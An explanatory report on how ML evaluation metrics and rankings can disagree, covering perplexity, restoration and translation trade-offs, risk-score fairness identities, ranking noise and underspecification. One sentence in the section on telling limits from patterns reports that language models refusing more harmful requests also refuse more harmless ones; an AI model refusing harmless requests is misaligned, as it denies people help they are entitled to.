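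The best layer depended on the human measure. In a slower task, where people chose which of two words continued a story, the last fifth of the layers did about 7.5 times as well as the second fifth. Larger models may have some advantage when only the best layer counts, because they have more layers to choose from. Even so, the original result now supports only the claim that large models' final predictions differ from human expectations, not that the models contain nothing like those expectations.

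Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a reason why language models' predictions fit reading times worse at the end of training than earlier. Readers usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, which may be too short to use much context. In data from 470 readers, the best simple predictors were the frequency of the word itself and its frequency after the previous word, while statistics based on longer sequences did worse. Language models learn such short patterns early in training, and their predictions generally fit reading times best when they most resembled these short-sequence statistics. The evidence is correlational, but the explanation accounts for both the early peak and the later decline.

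### What a finite test can measure

All these comparisons assume that a test on limited data can show which model is better on the chosen metric. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible, given two models and a random sample from the true distribution. A metric is *strongly evaluable* if some procedure, given enough data, can pick a model at most ε worse than the other with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the models and the true distribution are. It is *weakly evaluable* if, under the same conditions, some procedure can pick a model whose distance from the true distribution is at most c times the other's, plus ε, for some fixed c.

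| Metric | Can a finite sample rank two models by it? |
|---|---|
| Difference from real data on one bounded test, such as whether code is correct | Yes, strongly |
| Largest difference over a limited class of yes-no tests | Yes, strongly |
| Largest difference over all yes-no tests (*total variation distance*) | Only weakly, with c = 3 |
| KL divergence | No, not even weakly |

"Limited" here means the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of data points the tests can sort into yes and no in every possible way.

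The negative result for KL divergence matters most for perplexity, because expected log loss equals KL divergence plus a constant that is the same for every model. The proof uses two models that assign the same probability to every document except two, X and Y. The first model gives X a probability of one in a million and Y a probability smaller by a factor of e^(10 million). The second swaps these probabilities. If the first model is the true distribution, the second has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from it. But a test set of 10,000 documents has a 99% chance of including neither X nor Y, in which case the two models get identical scores. More data would reveal the difference, but for a test set of any size there is a similar pair of models whose X and Y are so rare that it would probably include neither.

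Perplexity and total variation distance can also rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model E matches the true distribution except that it gives zero probability to one document in 10,000, and model F writes gibberish half the time but otherwise matches the true distribution. Their total variation distances from the truth are 0.0001 and 0.5, so E is much better on that measure. But a test set of 100,000 documents will almost certainly include one to which E gives zero probability, which makes E's perplexity infinite. F loses only log 2 = 0.69 nats per document, so it has the better perplexity. Ivanov gives a similar example, a model that never outputs the letter Z but is otherwise arbitrarily capable.

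Aiyer and colleagues prove that perplexity ranks models correctly by total variation distance if at least one of them gives every document nearly its true probability. This condition is very hard to meet for text. A model that is off by just 0.01 nats per token, always in the same direction, gets the probability of a 1,000-token document wrong by a factor of about 22,000. Perplexity's usefulness for comparing real language models therefore has to be tested on the kinds of models and tasks in question.

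## Trade-offs that no model can escape

A generative model can have both excellent likelihood and convincing samples, even though neither guarantees the other. For some other pairs of criteria, researchers have proved that no model can be best on both. For example, by Yang's theorem, no selection rule can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. Similar proofs exist for restored images, translations and risk scores, and each depends on how it defines the criteria.

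### Accuracy and realism in restored images

An image-restoration program receives a degraded picture, such as a blurred or noisy photograph, and tries to reconstruct the original. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, compare these programs on two criteria. *Distortion* is the average difference between the restored image and the original, for instance the mean squared error. *Perceptual quality* is how closely the program's output as a whole resembles real photographs, whether or not any particular image resembles its original. If an ideal observer sees an image that is equally likely to be real or restored, the observer's chance of telling which is

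½ + ½ × (total variation distance between restored and real images)

This is 50% when the two distributions are identical and 100% when they never overlap.

Suppose the original is a single number, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the degradation has destroyed all information about it. A program that always answers 0 is off by 1 every time, so its mean squared error is 1, the lowest possible. But real values are never 0, so an observer can always tell its output from real data. A program that answers +1 or −1 at random produces output that looks exactly like real data. Half its answers are right and half are off by 2, so its mean squared error is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2.

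The same is true of photo restoration. When many originals could have produced the same degraded picture, the restoration with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which is blurry.

Choosing another distortion measure may remove the conflict in one setting but not in general. Suppose the measure counts only whether the answer is exactly right. If +1 and −1 are equally likely, a program that picks between them at random answers in realistic proportions and is wrong half the time, and no program can do better. Always answering +1 is equally accurate but looks nothing like real data. If +1 has a probability of 60%, the most accurate program always answers +1 and is wrong 40% of the time, while one that answers +1 and −1 at random in realistic proportions is wrong 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time.

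Blau and Michaeli proved that minimizing any distortion measure can produce output that looks unreal if the degradation makes it impossible to recover the original with certainty. Either several programs tie for the lowest distortion and at least one produces output that looks unreal, or a single program wins and an arbitrarily small change in the data can make its output look unreal. In their test on noisy images of handwritten digits, the program with the lowest squared error produced blurry digits. A program that chose the most probable image avoided the blur but returned more blank images as the noise increased.

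The proof also shows that, for squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible error, so the example with +1 and −1 is the worst case. A program can achieve perfect realism within this limit by picking at random among the originals that could have produced the degraded picture, in proportion to their probabilities.

*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives an exact formula for the limit, which Freirich and co-authors proved in 2021:

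D(P) = D\* + (max{P\* − P, 0})²

P is the greatest distance allowed between the restored and real distributions, and D(P) is the lowest mean squared error possible within that limit. D\* is the lowest error possible with no limit on distance, and P\* is the distance of the program that achieves it. The distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square shift in values needed to turn one distribution into the other.

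In the example, D\* and P\* are both 1. A program that answers +½ or −½ at random has a distance of 0.5 and an error of 1.25, so the first half of the improvement in realism raises the error by 0.25 and the second half raises it by 0.75. An observer could still identify every one of this program's answers as fake, since real values are never ½ or −½, but the Wasserstein distance measures how far off the values are rather than how easy they are to detect.

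### Accuracy and naturalness in translation

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) extends this theory to translation. One of its examples is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", which can be translated as "My teacher is nice", which sounds natural but omits that the teacher is a woman, or as "My female teacher is nice", which keeps that information but sounds odd.

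Accuracy here means the average score on any metric that compares a translation with the source text or with a human translation. Naturalness is how closely a system's translations, taken together, match ordinary text in the target language. A system that ignored its input and printed random sentences from German newspapers would be perfectly natural, but its output would be useless as translation.

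The theorem is about A(N), the highest accuracy that any system can reach with a naturalness of at least N. It has two parts:

1. A(N) never rises as N rises.
2. If the measure of distance between distributions is convex, A(N) is concave, so each further gain in naturalness costs at least as much accuracy as the one before.

The first part is true almost by definition, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. It would hold even if A(N) were flat, in which case there would be no conflict. Showing that there is a conflict therefore takes a separate argument. The most accurate system is perfectly natural only if the distribution of sentences it produces exactly matches that of ordinary text in the target language. Flamich and colleagues consider an exact match extremely unlikely, because what counts as natural German shouldn't depend on which language the text came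 from. The trade-off would disappear if "natural" were defined as whatever the most accurate system produces.

The argument does not include an estimate of how large the conflict is, but Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between close languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and greater between distant ones, such as German and Japanese.

The theory was tested on systems from WMT24, the 2024 edition of an annual translation competition. A language model generated 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the English–German test, and the best one was selected under many different weightings of accuracy and naturalness. Naturalness was measured by log-perplexity under another language model, which is a rough substitute because two very different collections of text can have the same average. The selected translations traced a curve of the predicted shape, and every system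 in the competition fell below it. But the curve overestimates what is possible, because the selection used the human reference translation, which a competing system doesn't see.

Flamich and colleagues also compared human ratings of the competing systems. Accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems, but the more accurate of the best systems tended to be less fluent, most clearly when translating from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. A system by the company Unbabel led on the automatic metrics, but human raters preferred others. Its developers had apparently optimized it for an accuracy metric, and its human ratings were strong on accuracy but weaker on fluency.

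### Error rates and predictive value in risk scores

COMPAS is a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

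Both findings can be true at once, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p, the *base rate*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the *false negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders without the label.
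- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of non-reoffenders with the label.

The identity comes from counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and the classifier has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, high-risk label (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All high-risk labels (previous row ÷ 0.7) | 500 | 300 |
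| Don't reoffend, high-risk label | 150 | 90 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False positive rate** | **150/500 = 30%** | **90/700 ≈ 13%** |

The base rates, the positive predictive value and the false negative rate determine the false positive rates, regardless of how the classifier works.

In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, the identity would give a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. ProPublica found a larger ratio because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants. These base rates are calculated from recorded offenses, so they may partly reflect how heavily the police patrol different neighborhoods. The identity would still hold, but equal PPV on such data wouldn't prove that people with the same label are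 equally likely to actually reoffend in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. If base rates differ and nobody can predict perfectly, no score can meet all three of these conditions:

1. It is calibrated within each group.
2. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
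3. People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) considers three broader notions of fairness. Each requires something to be the same in both groups: the distribution of scores, the distribution of scores among people with the same outcome, or the chance of reoffending at a given score. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of them.

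### Exceptions to the fairness results

The conflict disappears if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even when neither condition holds, it can also disappear if the outcome isn't yes or no. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone in the lower half gets a score of 0.25, and everyone in the upper half gets 0.75. One group is mostly in the lower half, but within each half the two groups have the same average outcome. The score is therefore calibrated for both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same score.

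Base rates can also change in response to the classifier. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that when people adjust their behavior to the classifier, equal error rates and equal PPV can both hold, even for groups in quite different circumstances. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect classifier can achieve this only if people's responses to it make the base rates equal.

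Using a separate threshold for each group can equalize error rates, but a high-risk label then implies a different level of risk in each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score applied to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 gives both groups a false positive rate of 26.9%, with a false negative rate of 26.6% in the second group. If the first group's false negative rate is about the same, people labeled high-risk have a 73% chance of reoffending in the first group but only 54% in the second.

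For many purposes, nearly equal error rates are enough. If the PPV in the table were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the false positive rates would be 7.8% and 3.3%, a gap of about 4 points instead of 17. But a small gap doesn't always mean the classifier is good. With the original PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.8, the gap would be 5 points because the classifier would label so few people high risk.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, searched five real datasets for sets of people to select that would nearly equalize PPV and both error rates between two groups, with a PPV of at most 70%. For employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, a solution existed however many people were selected. There was no solution for results on a Ukrainian school-leaving exam in German, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in cities, or for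 one pair of groups whose base rates were only 6 points apart. The search could use the true outcomes, so a model might not be able to find the same solutions from the available data.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that nearly meeting all their conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. This doesn't contradict the solutions that Bell and colleagues found, because how close prediction must be to perfect, or base rates to equal, depends on how large a deviation from the conditions is allowed.

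### Why two criteria can still rise together

A trade-off at the limit doesn't prevent a model that falls short of it from improving on both criteria. Here are five programs for the hidden number that is +1 or −1:

| Answer, chosen at random | Mean squared error | Wasserstein distance from real data |
|---|---|---|
| +3 or −3 | 10 | 2 |
| +2 or −2 | 5 | 1 |
| +1 or −1 | 2 | 0 |
| +½ or −½ | 1.25 | 0.5 |
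| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both the error and the distance from real data fall from the first row to the third. The last three programs are at the limit, so among them a lower error always comes with a greater distance from real data. Of the ten possible pairs of programs, six have the same order on both criteria, three have opposite orders, and one involves a tie. Someone who tested mostly poor programs would conclude that accuracy and realism go together.

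*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of adequacy (how well a translation conveys the meaning) and fluency in five sets of translation systems from the 2023 and 2024 competitions. Systems that ranked higher on adequacy usually ranked higher on fluency too, but the two ratings put 26% to 33% of system pairs in opposite order, depending on the set (Kendall's tau of 0.33 to 0.49).

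A combined score can hide disagreements between the criteria it combines. The systems differed more in adequacy than in fluency, so on average the ranking by total errors matched the adequacy ranking on 96% of pairs of systems and the fluency ranking on 76%.

### Telling a limit from a pattern

A proven limit applies to every model that meets its assumptions, including models that nobody has built yet, whereas a correlation describes only the models in a sample, and a new model can be an exception. The earlier finding that language models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones is a correlation across 53 models. No theorem requires this pattern, and a model that could reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones would do well on both.

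A negative correlation between two criteria among the best models is weak evidence of an unavoidable trade-off, because selection alone can produce one. Suppose many models have two independent scores, each spread evenly from 0 to 10, and nothing prevents a model from scoring 10 on both. Across all the models, the correlation is zero. Among those with a total above 15, it is −0.5, because a model with a low score on one criterion can reach that total only with a high score on the other.

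Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, found that human ratings of accuracy and fluency had a correlation of 0.39 across a large collection of competition translations. Among different translations of the same passage, however, the correlation was usually negative, and this is the relevant result for someone choosing among them. The overall correlation is positive because passages differ in difficulty, and an easy one tends to get translations that are both accurate and fluent.

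The proposed explanation for the negative correlation is also a selection effect. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a translation given its source is proportional to the product of an accuracy factor and a fluency factor. Good translations of a passage all have about the same overall probability, so a translation that is higher on one factor must be lower on the other. The trade-off among the best WMT24 systems could likewise come partly from considering only systems that are good overall.

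Showing that a conflict between criteria is a limit therefore requires a proof. The proof must cover the same criteria as the ranking, and its assumptions must hold. Blau and Michaeli's result doesn't apply if the degradation is fully reversible, and Chouldechova's doesn't force a difference in error rates if the base rates are equal. A conflict without a proof may last for years, but a single model that beats the supposed limit on both criteria disproves that limit.

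### How close leading systems are

The evidence from photographs suggests a trade-off but doesn't settle the question. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge images to four times their size. None combined very low distortion with very good realism, and among the programs that came closest, the more realistic ones had more distortion. The most realistic programs had nearly twice the mean squared error of the most accurate ones. In theory, perfect realism should at most double the mean squared error.

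But that factor of two applies to the lowest possible error, which nobody knows for photographs, and not to the lowest error achieved so far. If the lowest possible mean squared error were half that of today's most accurate program, a future program could match today's best accuracy with perfect realism. Researchers can trace the limit by blending the most accurate estimator with the best perfectly realistic one, but *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model* (2025) notes that these estimators may not be available in practice.

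Researchers can estimate the limit better with simpler data. Blau and Michaeli trained a GAN on the noisy digits to balance squared error against realism, and its results came close to the estimated limit. At one setting, its images had the same error as those from the program that chose the most probable image but looked far more realistic, so that program was well short of the limit.

The translation evidence suggests that some leading systems in 2024 were approaching the point where improving on one criterion means getting worse on another. How close they were is unknown, because the curve they fell below overstated what is achievable. The data also predate the current generation of language models.

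For risk scores, Chouldechova's identity holds exactly for every classifier, good or bad, so the useful question is how much unfairness remains to be divided up. Elzayn and Goldin proved that for a score that is calibrated overall and a yes-or-no outcome, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and score differences between people with the same outcome equals

mean squared error × (group A's share of those who reoffend − its share of those who don't)

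In the example with two groups of 1,000, a high-risk label means a 70% chance of reoffending and no label means a 20% chance. Using these probabilities as scores gives a mean squared error of 0.18. Group A makes up 62.5% of those who reoffend and 41.7% of those who don't, a difference of 0.208, so the total is 0.18 × 0.208 = 0.0375. Halving the mean squared error would halve the total. A low total doesn't prove that a model is fair, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

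The results of Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on the COMPAS data closely matched the formula. Giving the models more information about defendants lowered error and total unfairness. Standard methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and also raised the total because they made the predictions less accurate.

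## Why the top of one ranking is not the top of another

Two criteria can have different winners even when nothing forces a trade-off and models that do well on one usually do well on the other. This can happen whenever the correlation between the criteria is below 1. Reversals are most common among models with similar scores, and the top models' scores are often close.

### How often two models change places

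Suppose that models' scores on two criteria are jointly normal with correlation r. Pick two models at random. The chance that the one ahead on the first criterion is also ahead on the second is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This is 67% for r = 0.5, 80% for r = 0.8 and 86% for r = 0.9.

To see why, let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two models on the two criteria, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with correlation r. Then d₂ = r·d₁ + √(1 − r²)·z, where z is a standard normal variable independent of d₁. If we plot d₁ against z, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The models' order reverses when d₁ and d₂ have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges, each with an angle whose cosine is r. For r = 0.8 the angle is 36.9°, so the chance of a reversal is 2 × 36.9/360, or about 20%.

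The chances of 67%, 80% and 86% correspond to expected Kendall's tau values of 0.33, 0.59 and 0.71. The four house-price models had a tau of 0.33 between accuracy and speed, which is about what we would expect if the two criteria had a correlation of 0.5.

These figures are averages over all pairs of models, and models with close scores switch order far more often. If one model leads another by g standard deviations (SD) on the first criterion, its chance of also leading on the second is Φ(rg/√(2(1 − r²))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

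| Lead on the first criterion | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| 0.5 SD | 58% | 68% | 77% |
| 1 SD | 66% | 83% | 93% |
| 2 SD | 79% | 97% | 99.8% |

Even at r = 0.9, a lead of 0.1 SD is barely better than a coin toss as a guide to the other criterion.

### Regression toward the mean

If two criteria correlate at r = 0.8, a model that is 2 SD above average on one will on average be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 SD above average on the other, which moves it from the top 2.3% to about the top 5.5%. This is *regression toward the mean*. Individual models scatter around the expected value with an SD of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so some do better on the second criterion than on the first. Likewise, models 2 SD above average on the second criterion are on average 1.6 SD above average on the first.

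The person who ranks highest on a trait may not rank highest on an outcome that the trait improves, even if being extreme has no drawbacks. Lewis (2014) shows this with an example in the forum essay *Why the tails come apart*, while granting that such drawbacks are probably common (very tall basketball players, for instance, may be less agile). Suppose wealth is the sum of two equally important and independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are 4 SD above average in intelligence, around 500 will be 3 SD above. The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 SD above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. The most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 SD above, for a total of 6. The richest person is therefore more likely to come from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, although extra intelligence always helps.

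On a scatter plot, the points form an ellipse. Its rightmost point is not its highest point unless the correlation is perfect and the ellipse collapses into a line. (One passage in the essay uses R² to calculate how far scores regress, but the right quantity is r. An R² of 0.5 means an r of 0.71, so 4 SD on one variable predicts 2.8 on the other, not 2.)

If the correlation between two criteria is fixed below 1, the chance that the same model ranks first on both falls toward zero as the number of models grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an article on gwern.net, uses simulations to estimate the correlation needed for a 50% chance that the same item comes first on both lists. It is about 0.78 for 10 items, 0.89 for 50 and 0.91 for 100. Different winners on two criteria are therefore weak evidence that the criteria are unrelated.

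If nothing else is known, the leader on the first criterion is still the best choice for the second. With ten models and a correlation of 0.8 between the criteria, the leader on the first will on average score 1.23 SD above the mean on the second, and the leader on the second will average 1.54 SD above it. A buyer who relies on the first ranking loses about 0.3 SD on average, much less than a buyer who chooses at random.

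### Range restriction

A correlation calculated over all models, weak and strong, exaggerates how well two rankings agree among the strong ones. Let x and y be a model's scores on the two criteria, in SD from the average, and write y = rx + e. The remainder e is unrelated to x and has variance 1 − r². Now keep only a group of models whose spread in x is u times the original. If the slope and the variance of e stay the same, the correlation within the group is

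r′ = ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, this is 0.27/√(0.0729 + 0.19) ≈ 0.53. The part of y that x predicts shrinks from 0.9 to 0.27 SD, while the unpredictable part stays at 0.44 SD. If scores within the group are also roughly normal, the chance that a random pair of models has the same order on x and y falls from 86% to 68%.

Selecting only high scorers on one criterion weakens its correlation with another, an effect statisticians call *range restriction*. In a large normal population where two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, the correlation falls to 0.78 among the top half on one criterion, 0.65 among the top tenth, and 0.54 among the top hundredth. The lower correlation is the relevant one for someone choosing among leading models, even though the relationship between the criteria is the same at every level.

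The formula applies when models are selected on x alone. Selecting them by their total on both criteria lowers the correlation further and can make it negative, as in the example where two independent scores had a correlation of −0.5 among models with high totals.

### How real leaderboards differ from the normal model

The formula for pairs depends only on the order of the models, so it holds even if the raw scores are not jointly normal, provided they become so after stretching or squeezing each scale in a way that preserves that order. In that case, r must be the correlation on the new scales. A ceiling is a bigger problem, because when several models score close to 100%, the test can no longer separate them, whatever their true differences.

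Many models share training data, methods or a common base model, so a leaderboard of 50 may contain far less information about the correlation between two criteria than 50 unrelated models would. The relationship can also change with ability, for example when weak models fail both tests for the same reason and strong ones fail for different reasons.

Leaders are often closer together than a normal distribution would predict. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined the scores of nine models from 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%, with an SD of 7.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, 0.8 points (0.1 SD) ahead of GPT-4o. In nine random draws from a normal distribution, the average gap between first and second is 0.55 SD. By the table above, a lead of 0.1 SD would carry over to a second criterion only 56% of the time, even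 if the two criteria had a correlation of 0.9. In *Lost in Benchmarks*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues express concern that language-model benchmarks separate top models poorly and that leaderboards contradict one another.

### Sampling error

Some disagreements between rankings come only from the choice of test questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models, tested on independent samples, is √2 times as large, or 4 points, so an observed lead of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

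Testing both models on the same questions usually narrows the error. Suppose A gets 160 of 200 right and B gets 168, a lead of 4 points for B. With separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points. With shared questions, only those that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If B alone is right on 14 and A alone on 6, the standard error is

√((20/200 − 0.04²)/200) ≈ 2.2 points

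The gain in precision comes from the models' tendency to miss the same questions. If their errors were unrelated, only one of them would be right on about 59 questions, and the standard error would be 3.8 again. If each tended to succeed where the other failed, the standard error would be even larger.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a difference on shared questions is about the same as that of a single model's score. Here that is 2.8 points instead of 4. But the error varies from pair to pair because similar models share more of their mistakes, so a leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show accurately which differences are reliable.

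Wang also distinguishes two kinds of noise. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question on different tries. Averaging over many tries reduces only prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different at the usual 5% level if the analysis treats their questions as separate samples. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many tries lowers it to between 2 and 4.

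Miller (2024) calculated in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a benchmark needs about 970 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, under favorable assumptions that include no prediction noise. Related questions provide less information than independent ones. In Miller's tests, accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34.

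Counting wins across benchmarks can mislead because it ignores the uncertainty in each score difference. In Miller's invented example, the model Galleon beats the model Dreadnought by 2.5 points on one test (standard error of the difference 0.7) but loses by 3.1 points on a second (2.1) and 2.7 on a third (1.7). Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, but Galleon's win is the only one that chance can't easily explain.

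Published standard errors may also be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. An error bar that is 50% too small should be twice as wide.

But sampling error is not a good explanation when a benchmark has enough questions, and MMLU has 14,042. Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the 2024 ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for 36 comparisons. But the models' individual answers weren't public, so Chandrahas had to treat the scores as if they came from separate samples. All three gaps would have been significant without the correction, and by Wang's rule, a comparison on shared questions would probably have found them significant even with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's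 lead on MMLU was probably real, but it was too small to be a good guide to which model would lead on another criterion.

### Telling noise from real disagreement

Sampling error also lowers the correlation between two rankings. Suppose the true accuracies of some leading models average about 80% with an SD of 3 points, and two benchmarks of 200 questions measure the same ability. The true variance is 9 and sampling adds 2.8² ≈ 8, so if every model gets its own random questions, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is 9/(9 + 8) ≈ 0.53. That is as low as in the range restriction example, even though the criteria here are the same. With 2,000 questions per benchmark, the correlation would be about 0.92. If the benchmarks measured different abilities, some disagreement would remain however many questions they had.

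Training the same model repeatedly shows how much of the variation in scores is noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs that adapted BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, to recognize paraphrases. The best 15% of runs on one set of examples were only 0.09% better than average on another. Error rates on the second set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test examples. Most of the differences between runs were therefore noise, so choosing the best runs on one set gained almost nothing on the other. For BERT-large, a larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the differences between its runs were real.

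### Underspecification

Models can also score equally on one test, with hardly any sampling error, and behave very differently on another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, traced many such cases to the training process. They call a process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Those models may rely on different patterns, and the usual test doesn't show which of them will work on other kinds of data.

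When a training process is underspecified, a sound model and a faulty one score the same, and arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which one emerges. Misleading training data is a different and more familiar problem. For example, one program for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks contained real information about the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on similar data, and every model trained to do well on that data would tend to have the same fault.

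D'Amour and colleagues varied such choices in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, then ran *stress tests* on the resulting models. A stress test might compare results between groups of patients, use images from a different camera, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes as it should. In every field, models with nearly equal scores on the ordinary test differed clearly on some stress tests. A general drop in performance wouldn't explain these differences, because it would have affected all the models alike. The results also suggest that requiring sound behavior need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

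An earlier experiment shows how large the differences can be. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

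McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to detect whether models rely on shared words instead of grammar. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that uses only the shared words will predict that it does. On examples like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The copies were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories of test sentences, so the variation was concentrated where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The shortcut seldom gave wrong answers on ordinary examples, which is why the copies' scores on those hardly differed.

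*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and co-authors, which found that the copies using grammar and those using the shortcut lay in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. Training had produced two different solutions that the standard test could not distinguish.

### "Benchmark Illusion"

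These early experiments compared copies of the same small model. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether different, much larger language models with similar scores are interchangeable. It used existing answers to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). For each pair of models, it calculated the share of questions on which their answers differed.

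| Pairs of models | Disagreement on MMLU-Pro | Disagreement on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16–76% | 17–70% |
| Similar accuracy | 16–66% | 17–65% |
| Both above 60% accuracy | 16–38% | 17–32% |

The prompts were fixed and the models always chose their most probable answer, so the differences didn't come from random sampling. Yang and Wang conclude that models that get seven out of ten questions right differ in which seven. The disagreement rates alone don't fully establish this, because two models that were right on exactly the same 70% of questions could still disagree on up to 30% by giving different wrong answers.

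The top models also agreed more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Two models with 70% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on at least 42% of questions, because exactly one of them would be right on 42%. The highest disagreement rate between any two of the strongest models was 38%.

Whether such disagreement matters depends on how someone uses the answers. Yang and Wang consider researchers who use a model to label texts and then analyze the labels. The analysis gives an unbiased estimate if the labeling errors average zero for every combination of values of the variables being studied. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because a model might make most of its few errors in one group.

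A simulated drug study of 10,000 patients illustrates the problem. In it, an annotator reads medical notes and records whether each patient had a bad reaction. The drug's true effect on the log-odds of a reaction is 1.0.

| Annotator | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of reactions among treated patients and 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
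| 3 | Misses 3% of reactions among treated patients and 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Annotator 1 ranks last on accuracy but gives the estimate closest to the truth. Annotators 2 and 3 have almost the same accuracy, yet one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous than it is. Yang and Wang chose these error patterns to show what is possible, so the simulation isn't evidence of how often real models behave this way.

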